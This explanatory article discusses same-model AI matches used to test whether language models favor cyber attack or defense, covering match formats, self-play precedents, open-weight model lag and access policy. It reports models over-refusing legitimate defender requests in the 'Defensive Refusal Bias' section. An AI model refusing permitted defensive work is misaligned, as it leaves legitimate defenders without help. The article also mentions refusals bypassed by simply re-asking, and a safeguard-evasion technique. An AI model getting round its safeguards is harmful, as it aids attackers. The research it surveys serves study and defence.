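# Using one AI model as both attacker and defender to test whether AI favors cyber offense or defense

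## What a same-model match is and what it is meant to measure

A same-model match is a contest in which copies of one AI model attack and defend computer systems against each other. In 2025, researchers started running these contests with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wanted evidence on whether AI models help attackers or defenders more as the models get better at computer security.

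Cyber attack and defense require overlapping skills, which makes it hard to tell which side AI favors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, point out that the ability to find software flaws quickly helps attackers exploit them and also helps defenders patch them first. They leave open which side gains more. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) interprets recent research as favoring the attacker, because defensive tools that look for flaws in advance struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict (for example, they need only one success and choose when to strike) and nine that defenders do (for example, they lay out the network and can watch it). Lohn considered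 how AI might change each one and concluded that the domain is too varied for a single answer.

### Balance and advantage

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must invest to succeed, compared with how much a defender must invest to stop the attack. The idea comes from the study of war, where a common rule of thumb is that an invading army needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, define the balance similarly for computer security. Lohn notes that it could also be defined by the damage attacks do, the leverage they give one state over another, or even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords, and doubts that any one definition could serve every purpose. An advantage of using investment is that an experimenter can measure some of it, in minutes, computing power or dollars.

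Net cyber advantage is the change AI makes to the balance by helping attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Suppose breaking into a firm costs $10,000 in skilled labor and preventing the break-in costs the firm $50,000. If AI halves both costs, defending still costs five times as much as attacking, so neither side has gained on the other. If AI instead cuts the attacker's cost to $5,000 and the firm's to $10,000, attacking is still cheaper, but AI has helped the defender more. Lohn thinks this change is the useful thing to know, because the dispute over which side was ahead before AI may never end.

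The direction of the shift may also depend on how much effort both sides put in. Murphy and Stone summarize an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about what happens when attacker and defender scale up together. When both sides invest little, extra effort tends to help the attacker, because any flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, extra effort tends to help the defender, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a thorough enough search can find them all. A test with one model, at one level of skill and with one time limit, therefore measures the balance only under those conditions, and the effect may well differ at other levels of skill or effort.

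### Why tests of attack alone cannot settle it

Most tests of AI hacking have no defender. In the usual format, a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant must break into a prepared system and steal a flag, a secret string that proves the break-in. Scores have risen quickly. In an earlier study at RAND, an American research organization, people given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

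That is a steep fall in the cost of an attack, but it doesn't show how the defender's costs changed, which may have fallen by less, as much or more. Sperisen and colleagues make this point about their own results and call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an intrusion. A passive target also makes the attacker look stronger, because nobody fixes the vulnerability during the attack, changes the stolen password or notices the strange login.

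Adding a separate test of defense would only partly fill this gap. A model might solve 80% of a set of hacking puzzles and 60% of a set of patching exercises just because the puzzles were easier. A match puts attack and defense on the same machine under the same time limit, which makes their success rates easier to compare, though it does not make the two tasks equally hard.

### What "same model" holds fixed

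A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a command's output, into a response, such as the next command. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Bengio and colleagues call this "scaffolding". Together, the model and harness make an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

In a same-model match, the attacker and defender run on the same model, but their harnesses can differ. To some extent they have to, since the two roles need different instructions. Some experimenters also vary the harness on purpose. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of game-theoretic guidance for security agents, ran every agent on one model, alias1, and gave guidance drawn from a map of possible attack routes to the attacker alone, to the defender alone or to both. Any effect of the guidance in those matches came from the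 harness.

In a mixed match, the attacker and defender run on different models. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes mixed matches in which alias1 plays GPT-5 and then Claude Sonnet 4, in 20-minute matches across ten machines. Wins in these matches help rank the models. A same-model match can't rank models, and what its result measures depends on the format.

### The symmetric format

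In the symmetric format, which security competitions call attack-defense capture-the-flag, each team defends its own copy of a vulnerable system while attacking the other team's copy. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches, run on the commercial hacking platform Hack The Box with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role.

1. The platform drew a Linux machine with known flaws from its pool and gave each team an identical copy.
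2. Each team started two agents at once. The defending agent received the administrator password for its own machine. The attacking agent received only the network address of the opponent's.
3. The attacking agent scanned the target for running services and looked for a way in. Its first working foothold is called initial access. From there it could try for a user flag, worth 100 points, and a root flag, worth 200, which requires full control of the machine.
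4. Meanwhile the defending agent logged in to its own machine, searched for the same flaws and tried to patch them.
5. At two moments in the match the platform awarded up to 100 points for availability, meaning that the defended service still worked for its legitimate users. A defender who shut the service down to keep intruders out would lose these points.
6. After 15 minutes the team with the higher total won.

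Availability counts toward the score because otherwise the best defense would be to shut the service down. This also means a team can win without breaking into anything. A team that steals a user flag but loses half its availability points finishes with 200 points, the same as an opponent that stole nothing and kept its service running throughout.

### The one-sided format

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran matches on simulated networks of many machines, with one side only attacking and the other only defending. The attacking agent starts with an entry point and a set of objectives. It has to explore the network, exploit a flaw, move from machine to machine, gain higher privileges and steal data. The defending side works from inside the network, where it hardens systems, watches for intruders and responds during the attack. The researchers tried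 placing one defending agent at a bottleneck in the network, a separate agent on every machine, and a single agent with administrator access to all of them.

The attacker's score is the share of flags it captures or the number of machines it takes over. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran the same network without a defender, so the difference between the two runs shows what the defender contributed. Because one side only attacks and the other only defends, the match is closer to an ordinary intrusion than a contest in which two teams attack each other would be.

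### Why the winner of a symmetric match carries no information

When a model plays itself in the symmetric format, each team should win half of the decisive matches, whatever the model's abilities. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a contest between agents v and w by a payoff φ(v, w), positive when v has the better of it. If the rules treat both seats alike, swapping the players flips the sign:

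φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

When the agent plays itself, w = v, so φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), which means φ(v, v) = 0. If the payoff is the probability of winning minus one half, that probability must be exactly one half. If a share d of matches ends in a draw, each team wins (1 − d)/2 of all matches, which is still half of the decisive ones.

Attack-defense scoring is not strictly zero-sum, since both teams can lose availability points in the same match. Even so, a lemma in *Best Response Shaping* (2024) shows that two copies of one policy have the same expected reward in any symmetric game, provided that neither side has a better starting position.

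The record of wins, losses and draws reveals little in same-model matches, because a pure attacker and a pure defender can have identical records. Suppose a model breaks into every machine it meets, without disturbing the service, and never patches anything. Under the Hack The Box rules, it would draw every match against itself 500 to 500. A model that patches every flaw at once and never breaks in would also draw every match against itself, with a score of 200 to 200.

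A same-model match compares how often attacks succeed with how often defenses hold. Each team both attacks and defends, so a match supplies two attempts at each. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an attack can fail on an unpatched machine if the attacker misses the vulnerability, and a defender can fix one vulnerability while the intruder gets in through another. The experimenter therefore has to record the rates separately and decide what counts as a successful defense.

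The win rate is a modest check on the setup. If the first team kept winning, the likely cause would be some unfairness, such as an earlier start or a faster connection. The check is weak when there are few matches. Balassone and colleagues had 11 decisive matches, and a fair coin tossed 11 times splits 8 to 3 or more unevenly about 23% of the time.

In the one-sided format, the algebra does not apply because the seats differ, so the attacker's success rate is informative. But that rate combines the role gap and the setting effect. The role gap is the difference between a model's skill at attacking and its skill at defending. The setting effect is how far the targets, rules, time and information of the exercise favor one role, whoever plays it. An attacker may fail because the model defends better than it attacks, or because any competent defender with administrator access to every machine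 would have won. Success rates from symmetric matches also combine the two. Both teams face the same conditions, but on each team the defender starts with the administrator password and the attacker with a network address.

### Self-play as training and as measurement

"Self-play" usually refers to a way of training, not to a same-model match. In the textbook account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent learns a game by treating a copy of itself as part of the environment, which is how AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop that trains a new agent to beat the current one, then repeats with the new agent as the opponent. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies a version of this to language models, training an attacker and a collection of defenders at the same time so that each side adapts to the other. Its targets are the models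 themselves, not computer networks.

A same-model match used as a measurement keeps the model fixed between rounds, so repeated matches under the same conditions estimate one stable attack success rate. During training, the attacker and defenders may both be changing, so a falling success rate may mean that the defenders have improved or that the attacker has got worse.

The theory of self-play training does not apply here either. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in zero-sum games where both players see everything. With hidden information, it can cycle through strategies and produce ones that a new opponent easily exploits. Attackers and defenders of a network hide most of what they do from each other. A match between fixed models also involves no search for the best strategy,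 so its result describes how one model currently plays both roles, and much better play may be possible in either.

Researchers disagree about how useful a same-model match is. Balassone and colleagues put into practice the view that giving both roles to the same model under identical conditions directly tests whether AI is better at attacking or defending. The opposing view draws on Murphy and Stone, who argue that many organizations run old software, understaff their security teams and patch slowly, so attackers equipped with AI will often face defenders who have nothing comparable.

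## The case for putting one model on both sides

If a strong model breaks into a network that a weak model defends, it may have succeeded because attacking is easier than defending or because it is the better model. Using the same model on both sides rules out the second explanation.

### Removing the gap between models

A gap in ability between two models can be large enough to decide a contest by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found large differences on Dante, an undefended practice network with 27 flags. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags,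 Opus 4.5 at most 8, and alias2-mini, a small model that organizations can run on their own computers, only 1. If Astra beat a defender running on Sol, the win would therefore be weak evidence that attack is easier than defense.

A simple formula shows what a same-model match removes. Let A(m) be model m's skill at attacking, D(n) model n's skill at defending, and S the setting effect, which is positive when the exercise favors the attacker. If these simply add up, the attacker's margin of victory is

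A(m) − D(n) + S = [A(m) − A(n)] + [A(n) − D(n)] + S

The first bracket is the difference in attacking skill between the two models. The second is the defending model's role gap. When the same model is on both sides, the first bracket is zero, leaving only the role gap and the setting effect.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that a strong model scores 9 at attack and 8 at defense, a weak model scores 5 and 4, and the setting gives the defender 2 extra points. When the strong model attacks the weak one, the attacker finishes 3 points ahead (9 − 4 − 2), so anyone who saw only that match would conclude that attackers have the advantage. But when either model attacks itself, the attacker finishes 1 point behind (9 − 8 − 2 for the strong model, 5 − 4 − 2 for the weak one).

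An experimenter could also cancel the gap between the models by playing two mixed matches with the roles swapped. When the weak model attacks the strong one, it finishes 5 behind, and the average of +3 and −5 is again −1. But this depends on the skills simply adding together, and real success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the strong model always wins in both roles, attackers succeed in half of the matches, and the average can't be used to tell which role has the advantage. A same-model match avoids this problem and needs only one model.

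In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone and colleagues use the control to answer earlier arguments that AI favors attackers because they can easily retry failed attempts, while defenders patch slowly and cannot risk breaking the systems they protect. Slow patching, in hospitals for example, has more to do with organizations than with AI. In the Hack The Box matches, both roles worked on the same targets at the same time, which they describe as "isolating relative role difficulty". That description is fair if "role difficulty" includes both the role gap and the setting effect.

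They also suggest a more ambitious use of the method, starting from equal conditions and gradually adding realistic obstacles, such as a patch that needs several stages of approval or a fix that breaks other software. The change in the attacker's success rate at each step would then show how much that obstacle matters. Researchers can also vary the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues kept Opus 4.6 as the attacker and replaced the Opus 4.6 defender with alias2-mini. Being able to add such differences gradually is perhaps the best reason for running same-model matches, because an equal match can be a useful starting point even if real attackers and defenders are unequal.

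### The precedent from chess

Researchers had already used self-play to measure one side's advantage in a game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied how changes to the rules of chess would affect White's first-move advantage. Testing this with human players would have taken many people and many years, so they had AlphaZero play both colors.

They trained a separate network from scratch for classical chess and for each of nine variants, with the same settings and one million training steps each time. Each network then played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. Since AlphaZero tends to repeat the same game under the same conditions, they added some randomness to the first ten moves by each side. They measured the first-move advantage by White's expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a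 draw as ½:

e = P(White wins) + ½ P(draw)

A score of 50% means that moving first brings no advantage. The table gives the results for classical chess and three of the variants.

| Rules | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Pawns may also move back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Torpedo (pawns may advance two squares from anywhere) | 56.8% | 54.0% |

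Reasoning alone could not have settled some of these cases. Removing castling from chess, for instance, exposes the kings more, which might encourage attacks or make players too worried about their own king to attack. In AlphaZero's games, the change produced fewer draws and a larger advantage for White. Lohn's opposing lists of arguments about cyber conflict are just as hard to weigh against each other.

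Detecting a small edge also takes many games. With 10,000 games, the standard error of White's score is at most half a percentage point, so White's edge of 1.8 points in classical chess is very unlikely to be luck. Balassone and colleagues had 46 attempts at each role, for which the standard error can be as high as 7 points, so an edge as small as White's would be indistinguishable from luck.

White's advantage shrank in every variant when AlphaZero had more time to calculate. The measured advantage therefore depends on the level of play as well as the rules, and Tomašev and colleagues present the figures only as a preliminary guess at what would happen between humans. They also could not independently check that the ten networks were equally strong. They assumed so because the rule changes were small, and relied on Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, to help judge the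 quality of play.

### Where the analogy holds

A chess program playing itself resembles the one-sided format of a same-model match, because the two sides differ, with White moving first. If White wins more often over many games, that can't be because White is the better program. Changing one rule and playing again shows the effect of that rule. An experimenter could likewise give a network's defender a head start and see how far the attacker's success rate falls.

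The chess analogy is weaker for skill. White and Black have the same pieces, moves and aim, so a program that plays one color well will play the other about as well. The role gap is therefore close to zero, and White's score almost entirely reflects the rules. Attacking a network and defending it are quite different work. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) makes the same contrast between chess and military simulations, in which the two sides have different forces, starting positions and goals. What a program learns by playing one side of such a simulation may not help it much in playing the other.

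Using one model for both sides can cause problems when the roles differ, as they do in the old Nordic board game Tablut. In Tablut, 16 attackers try to capture a king while 8 defenders try to escort him to a corner. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) applied AlphaZero's method to the game and gave the network separate outputs for the two roles, because attackers and defenders must choose moves and judge positions differently.

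For the first 75 rounds of training, the program did about equally well in both roles, winning roughly 70–80% of its games against earlier versions of itself. After that, its win rate rose to 86% as attacker and fell to 52% as defender. By round 100, the attacker was winning about 65% of games when the program played itself. Lees and Matiisen suggest that either the rules favor the attacker or defending is harder to learn. They could not tell which from their experiment because it measured the two effects together, which in cyber matches are called the setting effect and the role gap. They might also have reached a different conclusion had they stopped training at round 75.

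Developers did not train language models to play both attacker and defender in a cyber exercise until they could barely improve in either role. A lopsided result could therefore come from the exercise itself or from uneven training in the two roles.

### The claim that defense keeps pace

Some supporters of same-model matches also predict that defense will keep up with offense, because attackers and defenders draw on the same improving technology. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that gains in attack are "matched by equivalent gains on the defense side". In *Certifying Ghosts* (July 2026), Mayoral-Vilches writes that "defensive capability tracks offensive capability as the frontier advances".

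The second paper criticizes the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law that sets security requirements for products with digital parts, for relying on an assessment made when a product goes on sale. AI agents can find new flaws the following week, so Mayoral-Vilches wants AI defenders to keep testing and repairing products for as long as people use them. This works only if an AI defender can keep up with an AI attacker.

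The weak form of the claim, that attack and defense require overlapping skills, is widely accepted. Anthropic made this point in April 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to put the model to defensive use, hoping to give defenders a lasting advantage, rather than concluding that they would keep pace on their own.

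The strong form of the claim is that attack and defense improve by the same amount, so that A(m) − D(m) in the formula above stays the same from one generation of models to the next. Shared skills do not guarantee this. A new model might be much better at chaining exploits together but only slightly better at patching a server without breaking it, in which case attackers would gain on defenders even though both roles had improved.

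Neither paper measures this over time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every match against a defender, so it can't be compared with an older or newer attacker. *Certifying Ghosts* cites that study and an earlier one by Balassone and colleagues, which used Claude Sonnet 4, but the two had different targets, time limits and measures of success, so comparing them can't establish a trend. In some of the simulated networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6, which is evidence against a tight link between the roles. The strong form is best treated as a prediction, which researchers could test by repeating one same-model exercise with successive models.

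The people making this claim also have a commercial interest in it. Mayoral-Vilches, an author of all three papers, works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security AI. Such a company benefits from a finding that AI defenders can keep up with attackers, provided that organizations deploy them. Alias Robotics developed CAI, the open-source harness that ran the agents in both sets of matches. *Certifying Ghosts* tests the company's Robot Immune System, a defensive product, on a humanoid robot and a lawn mower, and *Cybersecurity AI* ends by urging defenders to adopt CAI.

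The results may still be right. The studies include authors from universities in Italy and Austria and from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs security exercises, and they report failures as well as successes. But a replication by a group with no commercial interest in the results would be valuable. AISI's tests do not yet provide one, because as of July 2026 its simulated networks had no active defenders.

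### If everyone gets the same models

The last argument for same-model matches is that we may need to plan for attackers and defenders having equally capable models. Whoever has the best model today will not have it to themselves for long. Anthropic itself warned when it announced Mythos Preview that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

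Open-weight models are the main way for attackers and defenders to get the same model, because anyone can download, modify and run them on their own machines. Developers cannot monitor how people use these models or take them back. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desktop computer. His main example is a hacker of doubtful skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model.

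AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. A full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either version of Opus. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so its estimate does not show whether the gap has changed since July.

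If that pattern continues, any advantage from attacking or defending could last much longer than the advantage of having a better model, which will last for months. Results from a match between two different current models would soon be out of date. A same-model match would at least test for the longer-lasting advantage, even if researchers had to repeat it as models improved.

However, a lag of six months is long when models improve this fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had broken into the much better protected Zero Energy. Someone six months behind could therefore face a far more capable opponent, and the spread of older models does not stop the best ones from moving further ahead. It is reasonable to assume equal models for ordinary criminals and the firms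 they attack, who may all end up using the same cheap open-weight model, but not for a conflict in which one side, such as a government, keeps a stronger model to itself.

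## The objection that real attackers and defenders differ in models, access and incentives

In a same-model match, both sides use the same model, have the same freedom to use it and aim only to score well. Real attackers and defenders are rarely this similar. Most people who supply evidence for this objection were writing about cyber conflict in general, not about same-model matches. But if they are right, a match could end evenly even though attackers have a large advantage in practice.

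### Who has which model

Criminals can always download an open-weight model, so the lag between open and closed models gives some idea of how far they trail the best-equipped defenders. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months by matching open models with closed ones that performed about as well and counting the months between their release dates. The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, and the upper one from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking the network takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

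Open-weight models' lag may be longer for long attacks than for short tasks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, one of the long attacks, it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain such a long task. The estimate also covers only attack, so it does not show how far open-weight models trail at patching a server or spotting an intruder, which a firm relying on one for defense would need to know.

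Open-weight models can also fall further behind in ability while their lag in months stays the same. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, apparently did not. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

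Developers can also deliberately limit a model's hacking skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of its next model, K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how long such limits last once anyone can modify the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, is often easy to reverse. AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

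A defender with the best closed model can therefore expect to be well ahead of an ordinary criminal, but most organizations are not in that position. In August 2025, Murphy and Stone distinguished "leading-edge" organizations, such as the large American technology firms, from "trailing-edge" ones. Leading-edge organizations have strong security teams and can quickly turn new research into better defenses, while trailing-edge ones often neglect precautions that have been standard for years. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

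Such neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. A profit-seeking attacker goes after a firm only if

pV > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a successful attack would bring in and c is what the attempt costs. Before AI, most stages of an attack needed a skilled person, and there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable firms. Many weak firms escaped because attacking them was not worth anyone's time.

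Suppose an attack on a small firm would bring in $5,000 and works one time in five, for an expected return of $1,000. If the attempt takes $3,000 of a skilled hacker's time, it isn't worth making. If an AI agent can do the same work for $100, the firm becomes a worthwhile target even though its security is no worse. Simulated attacks can already cost this little. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones with V4-Pro cost $1.19, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the more expensive models.

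Firms could respond by spending more on security, but Murphy and Stone expect many to wait until they are attacked, as firms have tended to do in the past. Firms also have less reason to prevent attacks when part of the damage falls on other people, such as customers whose personal data leak. Theories in which attackers and defenders increase their investment together don't apply to firms that aren't investing.

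In the notation used earlier, A(m) is a model's skill at attacking, D(m) its skill at defending and S the setting effect. Let D(h) be the defensive skill of a firm's existing human staff. An attacker with model m then has a margin of

A(m) − D(h) + S = [A(m) − D(m) + S] + [D(m) − D(h)]

A same-model match measures the first bracket. The second is how much better the model would defend the firm than its own staff do now. It might be small or even negative at a company with an excellent security team, but it could easily outweigh the first at a firm with nobody on duty overnight. A same-model match doesn't measure this second bracket, and the setting effect at a real firm will probably also differ from the one in the exercise.

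Murphy and Stone predicted a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that about a year later, in September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. So far this counts against the timing of the prediction more than the reasoning behind it. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which trailing-edge organizations are the least likely to have guarded against.

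Supporters of same-model matches can answer that a firm with no real defense will lose to almost any attacker, whichever role AI favors. The remedy is to give the firm an AI defender, and a same-model match tests whether that defender could cope with an equally capable attacker. If it loses badly, buying it would achieve little. This answer is good but incomplete, because the firm still has to install the agent, give it authority over its systems and act on what it finds. Murphy and Stone doubt that many trailing-edge firms could do so quickly, since much of what holds them back is old software and slow procedures, which better AI doesn't easily fix.

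### Who may use the model in full

Two people can use the same model and get different abilities from it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, and security teams do so through a Cyber Verification Program. The two cost the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so access to Mythos depends on approval rather than price.

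If the attacker ran on Fable and the defender on Mythos, they would share an underlying model, but Fable's safeguards might block many of the attacker's moves. If they swapped, the safeguards might hold back the defender. A fair comparison therefore needs equal access as well as equal models, and the experimenter should report which version both sides used.

Some people want defenders to have better access to AI models than attackers. Under this policy, called differential access, the more dangerous a model's hacking skills, the fewer people can use it. Developers would share a model with modest skills as widely as possible, perhaps by releasing its weights. They would offer a stronger one only to users whose identity and purpose they had checked. They would give the most dangerous models to a handful of trusted defenders, or might keep such a model and use it to test other organizations'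 security for them. Supporters hope that defenders will find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. AISI similarly sees the lag of open-weight models as a short window in which to prepare.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive program for Mythos Preview, is an early test of this policy. It gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to the model. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the flaws these firms disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Relative to that group, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures. They disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, but the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

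The fall in that share does not by itself show that the program prevented attacks. If disclosures more than double and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by more than half. Mosk does show that the firms found many additional flaws before attackers used them. Attackers might have found some of these later, in which case the program prevented harm, but they might never have found others. The comparison group is also weak because American firms may have differed from Chinese and Russian ones in other ways during the same months.

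Glasswing also helped firms that were already good at security. Developers will want to see more competence before sharing a more powerful model, so the firms with the fewest security staff are likely to get it last. Those firms may still benefit when a supplier uses the model to fix a product they rely on, which is why supporters of differential access often want software suppliers and security companies to get access first. Mosk points to another inequality, between firms in countries whose companies get early access and firms elsewhere.

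Governments can also take access away. US export controls, imposed after someone found a way around the safeguards, interrupted access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders who depended on these models had to manage without them, while criminals with downloaded copies of open-weight models were unaffected. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on July 1, 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable 5 now has a new classifier, a program that screens for misuse, and it blocks the technique used to get around the safeguards in over 99% of cases.

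*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers a country whose enemies attack with the best models, but whose own defenders can't use them because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. Human experts could not simply make up the difference, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank. The commentary therefore predicts that access to these tools will become part of the minimum for adequate defense.

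### When safeguards refuse defenders

Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate defenders, because they have to ask about exploits and malware in much the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting deflections and uselessly vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

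Wording made a large difference:

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement that the user had authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorization, among requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack) and 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) include hardening among the main uses of AI they recommend to defenders.

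Oddly, saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) seems to make a model more likely to refuse. When Campbell and colleagues removed this statement from students' requests and kept the task the same, refusals of those requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The effect therefore doesn't seem to come only from students mentioning their authorization mostly when asking for something sensitive. The researchers suggest that training has made models more likely to refuse when they see such claims, because attackers often make them falsely.

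These models are about two years old, and the refusal rates of current ones may be very different. The study also has no matching figures for attackers, so it can't show which side safeguards hinder more. Campbell and colleagues argue that they hinder defenders more, because attackers can choose a model without safeguards or train the refusals away, while organizations tend to stick to approved products. They worry most about autonomous defensive agents, which they say cannot rephrase a refused request as a person would. That may be too pessimistic, since AISI's testers overcame V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request, and a program can do that too.

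Whether restricting a model helps defenders depends on what attackers would use instead. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a closed model scores 9 at attack and 8 at defense, and that its safeguards reduce these scores to 3 and 7. Suppose also that the best open-weight model scores 7 at attack. An attacker who cannot get the closed model without safeguards will switch to the open-weight model and lose 2 points rather than 6.

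- A defender with approval to use the full model loses nothing, so the restriction shifts the balance 2 points toward defense.
- A defender with the safeguarded version loses 1 point, so the shift toward defense is only 1 point.
- If the safeguards refused so many legitimate requests that this defender's score fell to 5, the defender would lose 3 points and the restriction would help the attacker.

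As open-weight models catch up, the attacker loses less from being shut out, but the defender's loss stays the same unless the developer improves the safeguards or approves more defenders.

A same-model match in which both sides have full access leaves out these access rules, and its supporters can reasonably say that it should. Governments and developers can change the rules within days, while the relative difficulty of attack and defense probably changes more slowly. The people who write the rules would also want to know that relative difficulty, because a model that is much better at attacking than at defending is riskier to release to everyone than one that does both equally well.

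### Who pays for mistakes

Even with the same model and the same access, defenders might not be able to use AI as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this argument in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

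An attacker mostly wants to know things like whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection, and attempts to find out produce a clear signal. For example, malware planted on a victim's machine either contacts its owner or stays silent. An AI agent can therefore try something, see the result and try again. Defensive work often gives no such signal, according to Martin's account of Chismon's argument. A quiet week might mean that the defenses held, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed the intruder.

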